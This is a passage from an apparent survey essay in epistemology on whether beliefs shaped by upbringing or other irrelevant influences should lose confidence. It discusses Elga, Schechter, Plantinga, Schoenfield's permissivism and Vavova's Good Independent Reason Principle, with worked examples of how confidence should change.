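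Elga thinks such discoveries should make people less confident only if they suggest that people have broken their own standards for good reasoning. He gives two versions of the story of the scholar who tossed a coin to choose between Oxford and Harvard. In one, both universities teach the same standards, but students trust the local experts too much and accept arguments that are bad by those standards. This should make the scholar less confident, like a pilot who works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair her reasoning without her noticing. She should become less sure of her answer, even if her calculation was perfect.

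In the other version, Oxford and Harvard teach different standards, and each group of students applies its own perfectly. Elga thinks the scholar has no special reason to doubt himself in this case. He admits that it would still be unsettling, and suggests this is because people reason that at most one of the two positions can be justified, so the scholar had at least a 50 per cent chance of ending up with an unjustified one. They conclude that the scholar shouldn't be confident that he got lucky, since he has no independent reason to think so.

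Elga compares this with a general sceptical argument: some sets of beliefs are coherent but unjustified, and nobody has an independent reason to think their own set isn't one of them, so nobody should be confident that it isn't. Both arguments depend on the step from having no *independent* reason to having no *good* reason. Elga doesn't say how to block that step, but he thinks that whatever blocks it in the sceptical argument will also block it in the scholar's, so the coin toss makes an old problem more vivid but no worse.

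The coin toss does give the scholar a definite number, though. Before the toss, he would reasonably have put his chance of ending up unjustified at 50 per cent or more. He can now conclude that he was almost certainly lucky if he may rely on his present view that Oxford's arguments are good, but if he has to set those arguments aside, his estimate returns to 50 per cent.

Elga considers an objection suggested by Gideon Rosen and Susanna Rinard. Suppose you learn that someone tossed a coin while you slept. If it landed tails, they put your brain in a vat and fed it the experiences you would have had anyway. It would be silly to say "How lucky I am that it landed heads!" and carry on as before, so it is hard to see why the scholar should be allowed to say something similar about Oxford.

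Elga answers that we can step back from how things look and correct for it, as drivers do when they read on the side mirror that objects may be closer than they appear. He thinks we can't step back from our considered judgments in the same way. If it were never reasonable to stand by a judgment you know came from a coin toss, no reasonable person could learn that her current way of judging came from one. But Jill's parents could show her the two drugs, a video of the toss and an old newspaper report about it, and she would be foolish not to believe them.

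This is less absurd than Elga suggests, because Jill could believe her parents and suspend judgment about God. He stipulates that the treatment still affects what she thinks about God after she learns about the treatment. But the belief she ends up with might still be unreasonable. His argument is stronger when applied to a person's most basic ways of reasoning, because nobody can suspend all of those and still work out whether to trust them.

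### Whether good luck needs an explanation

In *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, Joshua Schechter replies that learning about an irrelevant influence often should lower a person's confidence, even if she has followed her own standards perfectly. He first notes that Elga's view would give mathematical Platonists an easy answer to a well-known objection. Platonists believe that numbers exist outside space and time and have no effects on anything. The objection, which goes back to Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field, is that Platonists can't explain why our mathematical beliefs are mostly true. If Elga is right, they can answer that we are just lucky. Many philosophers find the objection compelling, so Schechter thinks we would need a very good reason to dismiss it so easily.

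Schechter's main argument is that Elga leaves out cases in which a person has reasoned exactly as her standards require, but those same standards require her to become less confident when she learns where they came from. Schechter thinks many of our actual standards are like this, because we prefer theories that explain striking facts to theories that treat them as accidents. Being generally right about some subject would be a striking fact. Someone who learns that she could be right only by accident can deny that it would be an accident, deny that being right is striking, or doubt that she is right. She will often have some reason to do each, so she should become at least a little less confident. Schechter leaves open whether this applies to our most fundamental rules of reasoning, since some philosophers have argued that nobody can rationally doubt those.

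Elga could accept much of this. He says people should worry if they break their own standards, and a person does that when her standards tell her to revise and she doesn't. The two sides would then disagree mainly about which standards people have. Elga could still say that someone with different standards, who sees nothing strange in being right by accident, has no reason to revise.

Schechter also questions Elga's explanation of the unsettling feeling. He imagines believing that there are many coherent sets of standards for some subject, that only one is correct, and that God implanted one of them in him. In one version, God chose the correct set because he wanted Schechter to have it, and in the other, God chose by tossing a coin many times. Schechter would find the second much more unsettling, although in both versions he knows about the alternatives and has no independent reason to think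 his own standards are correct. The difference is that only the first version explains why his standards would be correct.

This argument is stronger when there are more ways to be wrong. If God tossed a coin ten times to choose among 1,024 sets of standards, the chance of getting the correct one was less than one in a thousand. The scholar's luck is much less remarkable, since a single toss decided between two universities and one of them may well have been right. Someone who knows that there are hundreds of religions, and that birthplace largely decides which one a person joins, is more like the person with 1,024 possible sets of standards than like the scholar. A religion's teaching that God leads people to it can reassure a believer, but if other religions teach the same about themselves, it gives her no way to tell which of them is right.

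### Being born somewhere else

The British philosopher John Hick made birthplace central to his case for religious pluralism, the view that many religions are equally effective at changing people morally and spiritually. He opposed exclusivists, who believe that their own religion is true and that any religion that contradicts it is false. *Is Jesus the Only Savior?*, an article on a Christian apologetics site that rejects his pluralism, reports his point that someone born in the American South is likely to become a Christian, whereas someone born in Saudi Arabia is not. Hick thought a loving God would not exclude anyone from salvation. This appeal to God's love gives a Christian a reason to doubt that only Christians can be saved, but it doesn't show that she has misjudged the evidence for Christianity.

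Other critics argue that a Christian who would have been a Hindu if born in India has no good reason to be an exclusivist. Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher and a Christian exclusivist, replied that the same argument would apply to pluralists. *Alvin Plantinga*, a teaching outline on a College of Charleston website, gives his example that a pluralist probably wouldn't have been one if born in medieval France, but nobody thinks this shows that pluralists have no good reasons for their view. The outline adds that someone who opposes anti-Semitism might have been an anti-Semite if born in Nazi Germany, but still has good reasons to oppose it.

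A pluralist could answer that people in medieval France knew very little about other religions, so his medieval counterpart would have had different evidence about religion, just as he would have had about bacteria. But Plantinga only needs a present-day example, in which the pluralist grew up in a devout home, read the same books about world religions, and remained an exclusivist.

Plantinga's reply works against anyone who thinks that birthplace alone shows a belief to be unjustified, since by that rule pluralism is unjustified too. Given his reply, pluralists also can't treat their view as neutral and needing no defence. But the reply doesn't show that exclusivists may stay as confident as they are, because a pluralist could conclude that both sides should be less sure. According to the outline, Plantinga himself allowed that the great variety of religions could weaken a believer's conviction.

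Some upbringings are also less trustworthy than others. An opponent of anti-Semitism can point out that the Nazi state censored its critics, filled schools with propaganda and punished dissent, which are all reasons to distrust what it taught about any subject. A Christian who thinks a Hindu upbringing is misleading would need to find a comparable fault in it. If the only fault she can name is that it teaches Hinduism, she is assuming what she set out to show.

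### Reasons that are as good, and reasons that only seem so

Richard Chappell's *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* distinguishes between thinking that the other side's reasons really are as strong as one's own and thinking that they only seem as strong to people on that side. Cohen can keep his belief and call himself lucky only if he thinks that Harvard's reasons merely seem as strong. Chappell sums up the case where someone thinks the reasons really are as strong as "humility + metacoherence = agnosticism", where metacoherence means that people's confidence in a claim matches how well they think all the evidence supports it.

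The origin of the belief gives no separate reason for doubt in either case. Chappell thinks that religious diversity should undermine beliefs that rest on religious experience, because a Christian has no reason to trust her own experiences more than a Muslim's. But he suspects there were already independent grounds for doubting such experiences, and that diversity only makes those grounds easier to notice. He adds that whether anyone actually disagrees makes no essential difference. He thus goes further than White, who thought disagreement was often the real problem.

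One reader asked whether this means everyone must think they had perfect luck, since each of us will judge our own reasons to be better. Chappell said no, because a person can be confident of each of her beliefs and still expect some to be false. For example, someone who is 95 per cent sure of each of 100 independent beliefs should expect about five to be false, and should think there is less than a 1 per cent chance that all 100 are true. So she can think she was probably lucky on each question without thinking she was lucky on all of them.

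Another reader asked whether the difference between religion and the shape of the earth is simply that the arguments about the earth are strong and the religious ones weak. Chappell replied "pretty much" and added that flat-earthers should give up their belief because the evidence is against it, whatever they think of their luck. This gives the right answer about the earth, but it doesn't help a believer who can't tell whether her rivals' reasons are as good as her own. If she has misjudged the evidence, their reasons may seem worse than hers even though they aren't.

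But she can allow for both possibilities. Suppose she would be 90 per cent confident of her creed if she were sure her reasons were better than her rivals', and 50 per cent confident if she were sure they were only as good. If she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her reasons are better and a 30 per cent chance that they are only as good, her overall confidence should be 78 per cent (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50). If learning about her upbringing makes her think the two possibilities equally likely, her confidence should fall to 70 per cent, even though she has learned nothing new about the creed.

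## The reply that more than one conclusion can be rational

Several of the arguments so far assume that when two people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, at least one of them has reasoned badly. Elga's scholar finds his coin toss unsettling because he thinks the Oxford and Harvard views can't both be justified. If they can, he would have ended up with a rational belief at either university, and it is less clear why the coin toss should worry him.

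*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) uses this idea to defend inherited beliefs. Schoenfield once told a very religious friend, whom she calls Carmen, that Carmen would not have all her religious beliefs if she had grown up somewhere else, and asked how she could be so sure she was right. Carmen had already thought of this and found it deeply troubling. Schoenfield argues that Carmen may well be entitled to keep her beliefs, provided she accepts that people who reject them can be just as rational as she is.

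### Uniqueness and permissivism

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence allows only one rational attitude to any claim, whether that is belief, disbelief, suspended judgment or an exact degree of confidence. Permissivism is the view that uniqueness is false. A mild permissivist might think only that 60 and 65 per cent confidence are both reasonable on the same evidence. Schoenfield defends a stronger version, in which one person can sometimes rationally believe a claim while another with the same evidence rationally disbelieves it. Carmen needs the stronger version because the person she might have been rejects her religion outright.

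The philosopher Gideon Rosen supports permissivism with the example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Some may be irrational, but they needn't be, since thoughtful people can review the same evidence carefully and still disagree. Schoenfield adds the examples of jurors who examine the same complicated evidence about a crime, and people who consider the arguments about acupuncture or the existence of God.

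Alvin Goldman pointed out that people seldom share all their evidence. Jurors hear the same witnesses, but each has had different experience of who tends to lie and why. A defender of uniqueness can therefore say that the jurors disagree because each has responded correctly to different evidence. Schoenfield accepts this explanation for some disagreements but not for the palaeontologists', because they get nearly all their relevant evidence from books and papers that any of them can read. If small differences in life experience, such as having shopped at more grocery stores in Ohio, counted as evidence about dinosaurs, we could no longer tell who was better informed, because a philosopher might have relevant evidence that a palaeontologist lacked.

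This reply is less convincing about religion. Prayer, bereavement and years spent among believers are much more plausibly relevant to whether God exists than grocery stores are to dinosaurs, and people can't share these experiences by exchanging papers. So religious disagreement, which matters most to Carmen, may be a poor example of permissivism.

Another argument for permissivism is that uniqueness requires an exact threshold for rational belief. Seeing 28 black ravens, for example, might make it rational to believe that all ravens are black when seeing 27 would not. Schoenfield doubts that anyone could find such a threshold by reasoning well, and she thinks the philosopher Rudolf Carnap failed to find general principles that would fix exact degrees of confidence. But this argument supports only mild permissivism. Even if 28 is no better a threshold than 29, it doesn't follow that someone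 who has seen 28 black ravens and no others could rationally believe that some ravens are *not* black.

Walker (2022), in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, observes that if uniqueness is true, at least one side in every philosophical dispute seems to have responded irrationally to the shared evidence. This is close to the conclusion Cohen found hard to believe about thoughtful people with inherited convictions.

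### Standards and the charge of arbitrariness

Schoenfield holds that two rational people can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence because they have different epistemic standards. She treats a set of standards as a function from any body of evidence to the attitude a person should have in response. The person must also expect that following her standards will leave her confident of truths and doubtful of falsehoods. Schoenfield thinks that more than one set of standards is rational, but not that every set is.

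A simple objection to permissivism is that evidence can't support both a claim and its denial, because whatever supports one counts equally against the other. Schoenfield agrees that evidence can't support both under any one way of weighing it. But she thinks there are several rational ways to weigh the same evidence, and these can favor different conclusions.

Roger White's charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer. Someone who thinks that belief and disbelief are equally rational seems to have no reason to prefer the one she has. White imagines two pills, one that makes people believe a claim and one that makes them disbelieve it. A person could study the evidence or swallow a pill at random. If the evidence permits both conclusions, a permissivist apparently has to regard the two methods as equally good, but anyone who cares about the truth would study the evidence.

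Schoenfield replies that a person will prefer studying the evidence to taking one of the pills, for a reason that depends on how the pill works. If it changes her belief but not her standards, it may leave her with a belief that her own standards reject, and she regards those standards as her best guide to the truth. If it changes her standards as well, she will be comfortable with the result afterwards, but she has no reason to want it now, because she would be giving up standards she trusts for others she trusts less.

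Schoenfield applies the same reasoning to Sally, an atheist who is impressed by the problem of evil and by the simplicity of a world without God. Sally grants that a theist can weigh these considerations differently and be just as rational, but she thinks her own way of weighing them is more likely to lead to the truth. This gives permissivists an answer to Cohen's second premise, which requires believers to think their grounds are better than their opponents'. Sally thinks hers are a better guide to the truth.

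Sally has no reason to think so that doesn't depend on her standards. As Ye (2019) reports, defenders of uniqueness reply that appealing to standards only moves the arbitrariness from a person's beliefs to her standards. Schoenfield answers that these defenders are no better off, because they can't give an independent argument that their own standards are the uniquely rational ones. White himself made a similar point against sceptics.

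But Schoenfield acknowledges in a note that the two sides are not quite in the same position. A defender of uniqueness who has reasoned well about many subjects can infer that he probably reasons well about this one too, and so that his standards here are rational. Sally can make the same inference, but for her it shows only that she has one of the rational sets of standards. Having a set that leads to the truth is then "sheer luck". Schoenfield doesn't consider this an objection, because permissivists already believe that good reasoning can take people only so far, but it is still a large concession when the luck depends on where a person was born.

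### Zapper, Community and Caveman

Schoenfield begins her argument about upbringing with cases in which people clearly should lose confidence. In one, you solve a logic problem and then learn that your teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to put a reason-distorting drug in your coffee. In another, called Zapper, you study evidence that proves either a claim or its denial, and you conclude that the claim is true. You then learn that a scientist tossed a coin and planned to zap your brain so that you would seem to see a good argument for the claim if it landed heads, or against the claim if it landed tails.

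You might lose confidence in these cases because your belief may be irrational or because it may be false. Both are serious possibilities here, so it is easy to overlook the difference. Schoenfield turns the two explanations into two principles:

- *Rational Independence*: suppose that, setting aside your reasoning about a claim, you reasonably think that if you reasoned your way to believing it, there would be a significant chance that your belief was not rational. Then if you do come to believe it that way, you should become significantly less confident.
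- *Truth Independence*: the same, except that the significant chance is that your belief was not true.

Under both principles, people must set aside the reasoning in question. Otherwise the victim in Zapper could argue that, since the claim is true and she believes it, the scientist can't have harmed her. A person can usually set the reasoning aside by asking what she would have expected before she started thinking about the question.

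In Community, you grew up among religious people and believe in God, for reasons you have thought about at length. You then learn that you find those reasons convincing only because of your community, and that you would have become an atheist on the same evidence if you had grown up elsewhere. Schoenfield observes that this case has the same structure as Zapper, with the community in place of the scientist. She assumes that belief and disbelief in God are both rational here, and suggests that readers who disagree substitute their own example.

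The two principles now give different results. If you had no view yet about God and knew only that one of the two communities would raise you, you could be sure of ending up with a rational belief, because both would give you rational standards. But you would have no idea whether the belief would be true. Rational Independence therefore allows you to keep your belief in God, while Truth Independence requires you to become much less confident of it.

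To decide between the principles, Schoenfield imagines Caveman, a perfectly rational being who considers the arguments about God alone in a cave, with no drugs, scientists or communities to influence him. He comes to believe in God but recognizes that someone else could rationally reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. If he sets aside his reasoning and the standards behind it, he has no reason to expect that he would pick the true one of the two rational answers. So if Truth Independence is correct, he must give up his belief too, even though nothing irrelevant influenced it.

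Anyone who knew that the evidence permitted two opposite beliefs would likewise be unable to keep either of them. Schoenfield therefore thinks Truth Independence would rule out permissive cases altogether. Since she has already argued for permissivism, she rejects the principle. Rational Independence is enough to explain the drug and Zapper cases, and it gives the believer in the Community case no reason for doubt.

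Someone could accept every step of this argument but take it as a reason to reject strong permissivism, if they find it more obvious that Caveman should doubt himself than that opposite beliefs can both be rational. Mild permissivism could still be compatible with Truth Independence. Suppose every rational person with Caveman's evidence would be between 60 and 70 per cent confident that God exists. Caveman could then set aside his own reasoning and still conclude that God probably exists, because every rational person with his evidence would think so.

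Schoenfield's defence also requires what she calls "a great deal of epistemic tolerance". When two friends split a restaurant bill and get different answers, both should lose confidence, because one of them has miscalculated. Carmen can stay confident when she meets an atheist only if she thinks neither of them has made such a mistake. A Christian who considers atheism unreasonable can't use this defence, nor can an egalitarian who thinks the same of his opponents' views.

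### Beliefs from childhood and from graduate school

Schoenfield is less sure that this reply works for Cohen's view of the analytic/synthetic distinction than for the believer in Community, even if philosophers can rationally disagree about the distinction. By the time someone reaches graduate school, he already has standards of his own, and they may imply a particular answer. If Oxford would lead him to one answer and Harvard to the other, his university may have led him to break those standards without noticing. His belief would then be irrational, and Rational Independence would apply. She thinks a belief from early childhood is less likely to conflict with a person's other beliefs, because it helped to shape them.

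Vavova takes this diagnosis as evidence that permissivism doesn't remove the problem of irrelevant influences. Someone may care about consistency and still accept inconsistent beliefs because of bias, poor memory or wishful thinking. If she learns that she has such a flaw, she has reason to worry, even if the evidence permits more than one conclusion. Only a permissivist who thought that any belief was rational could rule out such discoveries. Vavova also objects that an irrelevant influence might be evidence that a belief is false, not just irrational. Schoenfield's example of Caveman is meant to answer the second objection, but Schoenfield can accept the first, since she says the same about Cohen.

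So Carmen's position depends on whether childhood beliefs are safer, as Schoenfield claims. They plausibly fit well with beliefs formed later. A girl who learns that God watches over her may build her ideas about luck, duty and death around that belief. But if her upbringing also gave her those ideas, their agreement is unsurprising and does little to show that any of them is true.

Schoenfield's *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily* (2023) describes how far such doubts can spread. Its narrator believes that people don't return to earth as other life forms after they die. When she considers that this belief came from her upbringing, she also starts to doubt her beliefs about what happens to the mind at death and which religious texts are reliable, because they came from the same place. Once she has set all of these aside, she can't use them to argue her way back to the first belief.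 This is consistent with Schoenfield's earlier claim about whether childhood beliefs are rational. But if coherence makes childhood beliefs safe, it does the same for a perfectly consistent set of falsehoods that a child grows up with.

Childhood beliefs may also conflict with later ones more often than Schoenfield allows. A boy may learn that strangers are dishonest, decide as an adult that he should judge people individually, and never notice the tension. Cohen tested his view of the distinction against Quine's arguments, whereas many people never examine what they learned as small children. A child is also less able than a graduate student to notice that someone is teaching him bad standards. How thoroughly a person has checked a belief against her other beliefs is probably a better guide to whether the belief is justified than her age when she acquired it.

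### Knowing in advance what one will believe

Schoenfield admits that her view seems to contain a tension. She holds that Sally should refuse a pill that would give her different standards, but that if Sally discovers she took one years ago, she has no reason to give up the belief that resulted.

A principle called Reflection, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1984, makes the tension clearer. In Schoenfield's version, you should adopt an attitude now if you know that you will later hold it rationally and without having lost any information. For example, if you know that by this evening you will have good evidence that a bridge is closed, you should already believe it is closed. Your later self will know more than you do and will reason well, so you should treat her as an expert.

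White used a similar idea to argue for uniqueness. Suppose a student has no opinion about the analytic/synthetic distinction. He knows that he would accept it if he studied at Oxford and reject it if he studied at Harvard, rationally and on the same evidence either way. Then he learns that Oxford has accepted him and Harvard has turned him down. According to Reflection, he should start believing in the distinction as soon as he reads the letters, although they contain no evidence about it. If uniqueness is true, this problem can't arise, because he couldn't have been rational at both universities.

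Schoenfield replies that permissivists already have a reason to reject Reflection. An atheist may accept that her local priest is perfectly rational and knows more about the Bible than she does, but she won't defer to him about whether Jesus performed miracles, because he weighs the evidence differently. For the same reason, she shouldn't defer to a later version of herself who weighs it differently. Schoenfield therefore limits Reflection to cases in which a person's standards will stay the same, and calls the revised principle Permissive Reflection. The student's standards will change at Oxford, so the revised principle doesn't require him to adopt his later beliefs now.

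This makes her position consistent, but it still leaves the student in an odd situation. When the letters arrive, he has no reason to think the belief he is about to acquire will be true. A year later he will be confident of it, although he will have found no mistake in his earlier assessment. He will just be applying the standards he learned at Oxford, and if he had gone to Harvard he would have been equally confident of the opposite.

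### Three claims that cannot all be true

Skipper (2023), in *Can Arbitrary Beliefs Be Rational?*, argues that anyone who accepts arbitrary beliefs as rational has to give up one of two other attractive claims. In his example, you believe the Federal Police are corrupt, but realize that you probably wouldn't if you had grown up in a different neighbourhood. Apart from your beliefs about police corruption, you have no reason to think that your neighbourhood was more likely to give you true beliefs on such matters. He calls a belief like this arbitrary because you think that something with no bearing on the truth influenced it. He excludes beliefs that a person would have lacked in another age only because the evidence wasn't available, such as the belief that the earth circles the sun.

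Skipper's three claims are:

- *Rational Arbitrariness*: arbitrary beliefs can be rational.
- *Immodesty*: you should expect your own beliefs to be more accurate than any specific alternative.
- *No Luck*: it is never rational to credit yourself with a certain kind of luck in having true beliefs.

The case for Immodesty comes from the philosopher David Lewis. If you trusted a method and it implied that another method was more accurate, you should switch to the other one. To illustrate No Luck, Skipper uses another of White's examples. You have two pills that you can't tell apart. One will give you a true belief about some question and the other a false one. You swallow one, come to believe an answer, and conclude that since the answer is true, you must have picked the right pill by luck. If you did this with ten pairs of pills, you would have to conclude that you had picked the right pill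 every time.

Sally's case shows the conflict. She admits she has no independent reason to prefer her standards to the theist's. Immodesty implies that she should expect the beliefs she formed using her standards to be more accurate than the theist's. So she must think she was lucky to get her standards, which No Luck forbids. A permissivist could avoid the conflict by denying that people ever know that their evidence permits more than one conclusion, but Schoenfield finds that very implausible.

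Elga rejects No Luck because he thinks people can sometimes stand by their standards and count themselves lucky. Skipper objects that Elga reaches this conclusion by assuming the other two claims, so his argument doesn't help someone who hasn't decided which of the three to reject. Skipper also asks why crediting oneself with such luck seems so irrational if it can be rational. Schoenfield's discussion of pills suggests an explanation. A person who takes an ordinary belief pill still has her old standards, and by those standards she shouldn't trust the pill, whereas an upbringing supplies the standards themselves. But this wouldn't explain Schechter's example of a God who tosses coins to choose a person's standards, where the luck seems just as incredible.

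Schoenfield's later paper explores another possibility, rejecting Immodesty, with the example of a student about to begin a doctorate in neuroscience. The student has no opinion about whether the brain encodes smells by the spatial arrangement of the neurons that fire. Her old professor tells her that she will favour this theory if she goes to Columbia and doubt it if she goes to Arizona, although students at both read the same articles.

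If the student were exactly 50 per cent confident of the theory, she would have a good reason not to let either university sway her. A common measure of inaccuracy is the square of the distance between a person's confidence and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Confidence of 0.5 has an inaccuracy of 0.25 whether the theory is true or false. Confidence of 0.8 has an inaccuracy of 0.04 if the theory is true and 0.64 if it is false, which averages 0.34 for someone who thinks the two equally likely. Confidence of 0.2 gives the same average. So she should expect to be less accurate if either university changes her mind.

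But the student isn't 50 per cent confident. If she were, the slightest new evidence would tip her one way or the other, and it doesn't. She has no precise degree of confidence, so she can't do this calculation, and Schoenfield finds no other good reason, based on accuracy, for her to remain without an opinion. Likewise, a believer who sets aside an inherited belief and finds herself exactly 50 per cent confident has a reason to give it up. She may have no such reason if she finds that she has no opinion, as Schoenfield's narrator does when she sets aside her belief about reincarnation.

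Skipper thinks this only delays the problem. Once the student has a precise opinion, she should expect it to be more accurate than any other she might have adopted. She had no reason to adopt that one in particular, so she must again think she was lucky.

He is inclined to reject Rational Arbitrariness. Anyone who does so must explain what is wrong with the arguments for permissivism and answer White's worry that demanding independent support for our reasoning leads to general scepticism.

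Philosophers continued to debate permissivism after Skipper's paper. In *Are You Now or Have You Ever Been an Impermissivist?*, Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024) debated it on the assumption that accuracy is what matters in belief. Wu's *A Defense of Impurist Permissivism* (2023) drops that kind of restriction and argues that practical considerations can help determine which beliefs are rational. This would make some beliefs less arbitrary, since two people with the same evidence might have different practical reasons for their different beliefs. But practical reasons don't bear on whether a belief is true, so the belief would still be arbitrary in Skipper's sense. Carmen's faith might be good for her and her family, but that wouldn't explain how she could be so sure she was right.

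## Treating upbringing as evidence of error

Even if the evidence sometimes permits opposite conclusions, a person can still discover that she has judged it badly. Vavova bases her own answer to Cohen on this point. She thinks that learning where a belief came from should make someone less confident when it gives her good reason to think she is mistaken, and that otherwise it needn't. This lets her question some inherited beliefs without questioning them all.

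### The priming experiment

In her main example, you take part in an experiment. You watch a short video and then read data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients, a subject you know nothing about. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy even though she hates animals. When you get home, you find an email from the experimenters explaining that half the subjects saw a video with subliminal images, which primed them to read the data in a particular way. The priming worked on every one of them. The experimenters can't tell you which video you saw, but they warn you that you may be too confident.

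You can't settle the worry by reasoning that, since pet therapy works and you believe it does, you were lucky enough to see the harmless video. Yet the experimenter can reasonably consider herself lucky not to have been primed. Somebody may have primed her, just as she may be adopted without knowing it, but she has no evidence of either. You, however, have evidence of a 50 per cent chance that you saw the priming video.

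Vavova draws the same contrast with two conversations over coffee. In one, a friend remarks that the two of you might be brains in vats. In the other, she confesses that yesterday she tossed a coin to decide whether to put your brain in a vat and feed it the experience of this conversation, and she can't tell you how the coin landed. The remark only reminds you that you could be a brain in a vat, whereas the confession makes it as likely as not. Similarly, news about an upbringing should worry someone if it is more like evidence that their beliefs are wrong than a reminder that they could be.

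Some invented numbers show how much difference such news could make. Suppose that people who see the harmless video judge the data correctly 90 per cent of the time, while people who see the priming video are right only 50 per cent of the time. Then:

confidence = (chance of the harmless video × 0.9) + (chance of the priming video × 0.5)

If the two videos are equally likely, you should be 70 per cent confident that pet therapy works. If only one subject in ten saw the priming video, you should be 86 per cent confident, and if nine in ten saw it, 54 per cent. Vavova gives no formula, but she notes that a 70 per cent chance of priming should worry you much more than a 30 per cent chance, though even that is some reason to worry. Your confidence here would be 62 per cent if the chance of priming were 70 per cent, and 78 per cent if it were 30 per cent. The calculation assumes that you had no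 opinion about pet therapy beforehand, and that your belief gives you no clue about which video you saw.

Vavova's doctoral thesis, *Rational Humility and Other Epistemic Killjoys* (2010), contains an earlier version of the example, in which the data concern global warming. She adds a variant in which priming *improves* people's thinking by suppressing a natural tendency to commit some fallacy. This reverses the verdicts. A primed subject has no reason to worry when he learns that he would otherwise have believed something else, but the unprimed experimenter does. In both versions, something irrelevant has influenced the subject's belief, and he would have believed otherwise without it. The versions differ in whether that influence makes mistakes more or less likely. Parents and teachers generally hope that their influence on children is like the helpful priming.

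Vavova calls her rule the Good Independent Reason Principle. To the extent that someone has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about a claim, she must adjust her confidence in it accordingly, if she can. The reason must be independent of the claim itself and of the arguments and evidence she used to reach it, so she can't appeal to the pet-therapy data to show that she read the data properly.

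"Mistaken" here covers being irrational, unreliable, overconfident or inconsistent, as well as having a false belief. The principle doesn't specify how far to revise a belief or in which direction, because both depend on what the influence did. The strength of the reason to revise needn't match the size of the revision, so a person may have a very strong reason to become only slightly less confident. If she learns that something has distorted her thinking but not how, she may be unable to correct for it. Vavova compares this with knowing that you ought to give to charity but not how much.

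She says that most permissivists can accept the principle. But when the only risk is that a rational belief is false, the principle is close to Truth Independence, which Schoenfield rejects. So anyone who uses "mistaken" in the broad sense takes a side in the dispute about permissivism.

### When Cohen should worry

Vavova tests the principle on several versions of Cohen's choice between Oxford and Harvard. In one, each university hires a new chef, and one of the chefs sprinkles antidepressants on the food. As a side effect, the drug causes false beliefs that no facts can change. Cohen doesn't know which university hired that chef, so he is in much the same position as the subject of the priming experiment and should lose confidence. He is worse off in one respect, because he can't tell which of his beliefs the drug might have affected.

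Cohen's real situation involved no drugs, but Vavova thinks he probably should have worried there too. He considered Oxford and Harvard equally good and chose between them on a whim. Even after studying at Oxford, he didn't think it had given him a special insight he would have missed at Harvard. If there is a fact about whether the analytic/synthetic distinction is sound, many philosophers at one of the universities were wrong about it. Only Cohen's own view of the distinction suggested that the error was Harvard's. To remain confident, he would have to argue that he was wrong to rate the two equally because Harvard would have led him to reject a sound distinction. This is the same bad reasoning as "pet therapy works, so I must have seen the harmless video."

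She also describes a version in which Cohen needn't worry. Students sometimes follow a charismatic teacher as cultists follow a guru. If Quine had been extremely charismatic and Ayer a bore, Cohen could reasonably have thought that Harvard students were more likely than Oxford students to believe something merely because their teacher did. This reason would be independent because it wouldn't depend on the distinction or the arguments for it, even if he had learned about the effect in a psychology class that he would have taken only at Oxford.

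This allowance matters to anyone with an inherited conviction. A woman who wants to know whether her school misled her about God can use the history, statistics and psychology she learned there, without having to find beliefs her upbringing didn't influence.

Actual evidence is rarely as clear as evidence about chefs. Cohen's teacher at McGill told him that Quine could put Ayer "in his pocket". This could have meant that Quine was the better philosopher, which would be an independent reason to trust Harvard, or only that he was more formidable in argument, which would be a reason to suspect that Harvard's students were giving in to him. The principle requires Cohen to consider the remark but doesn't determine which way it counts.

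### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

Vavova's demand for independence resembles one in the literature on disagreement. Christensen argues in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011) that when I decide whether someone's dissent should change my mind, I should assess her opinion without relying on the reasoning behind my own. Otherwise an amateur could dismiss any number of experts on the ground that they disagree with him and he is right. Suppose two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first can't conclude that her friend made a mistake just because her own calculation gave $43.

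Another of Christensen's examples is closer to the case of upbringing. He imagines taking part in trials of a drug that impairs people's algebra but leaves them feeling as clear-headed as ever. Recordings of earlier sessions show him earnestly, even heatedly, defending conclusions that are obviously wrong. Today there is a 50 per cent chance that his pill is the real drug. He should be far less confident of his answer than usual, however clear his algebra seems to him.

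A stranger working on the same problem can ignore the pill, because it affects only Christensen's thinking. Similarly, Reggie's upbringing may give him a reason to doubt how well he has weighed the arguments about God, but someone from another country weighing the same arguments has no reason to consider Reggie's childhood.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objected that a rule like Christensen's amounts to throwing away evidence. Suppose that two people regard each other as equally reliable, and that their shared evidence supports 20 per cent confidence in some claim. One assesses the evidence correctly and arrives at 20 per cent, while the other makes a mistake and arrives at 80. If they give both opinions equal weight, they may both end up at 50 per cent. It then seems to make no difference that one of them reasoned well and the other badly.

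Christensen replies that a rule for responding to disagreement can't be expected to repair every other mistake. The person who started at 80 per cent has responded correctly to one piece of evidence, his friend's dissent, but his belief is still irrational because he misread the rest. The same is true of responding to facts about one's upbringing. If a man who learned racist doctrines as a child becomes a little less sure of them when he thinks about his childhood, he has taken one reasonable step, but he still has to deal with all the evidence against them.

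Independence can also make people more confident. In one of Christensen's examples, he is 92 per cent confident of something and then learns that an equally reliable friend has arrived at 91 per cent. He should become *more* confident, because her opinion makes it less likely that he has made a mistake. Similarly, a believer has some independent support for her view if she finds that many people from quite different homes have come to share it.

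### The demand for proof of reliability

Vavova's principle allows a person to keep her confidence until she has evidence of error. Vavova contrasts it with a stronger one, the No Independent Reason Principle, which requires a person to lower her confidence insofar as she *lacks* good independent reason to think she is not mistaken. To keep her confidence under this principle, she must first show that she is reliable.

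White thought that worries like Cohen's rested on the stronger demand, and he answered it by allowing people to endorse their own reasoning from within. Vavova thinks he gave up too much. Her weaker principle still prevents the subject of the priming experiment from simply declaring herself lucky, but it avoids general scepticism because it doesn't require people to prove that their faculties work. The stronger principle also can't distinguish the two conversations over coffee, because you can't independently prove that you aren't a brain in a vat whether your friend has confessed to tossing a coin or only made an idle remark.

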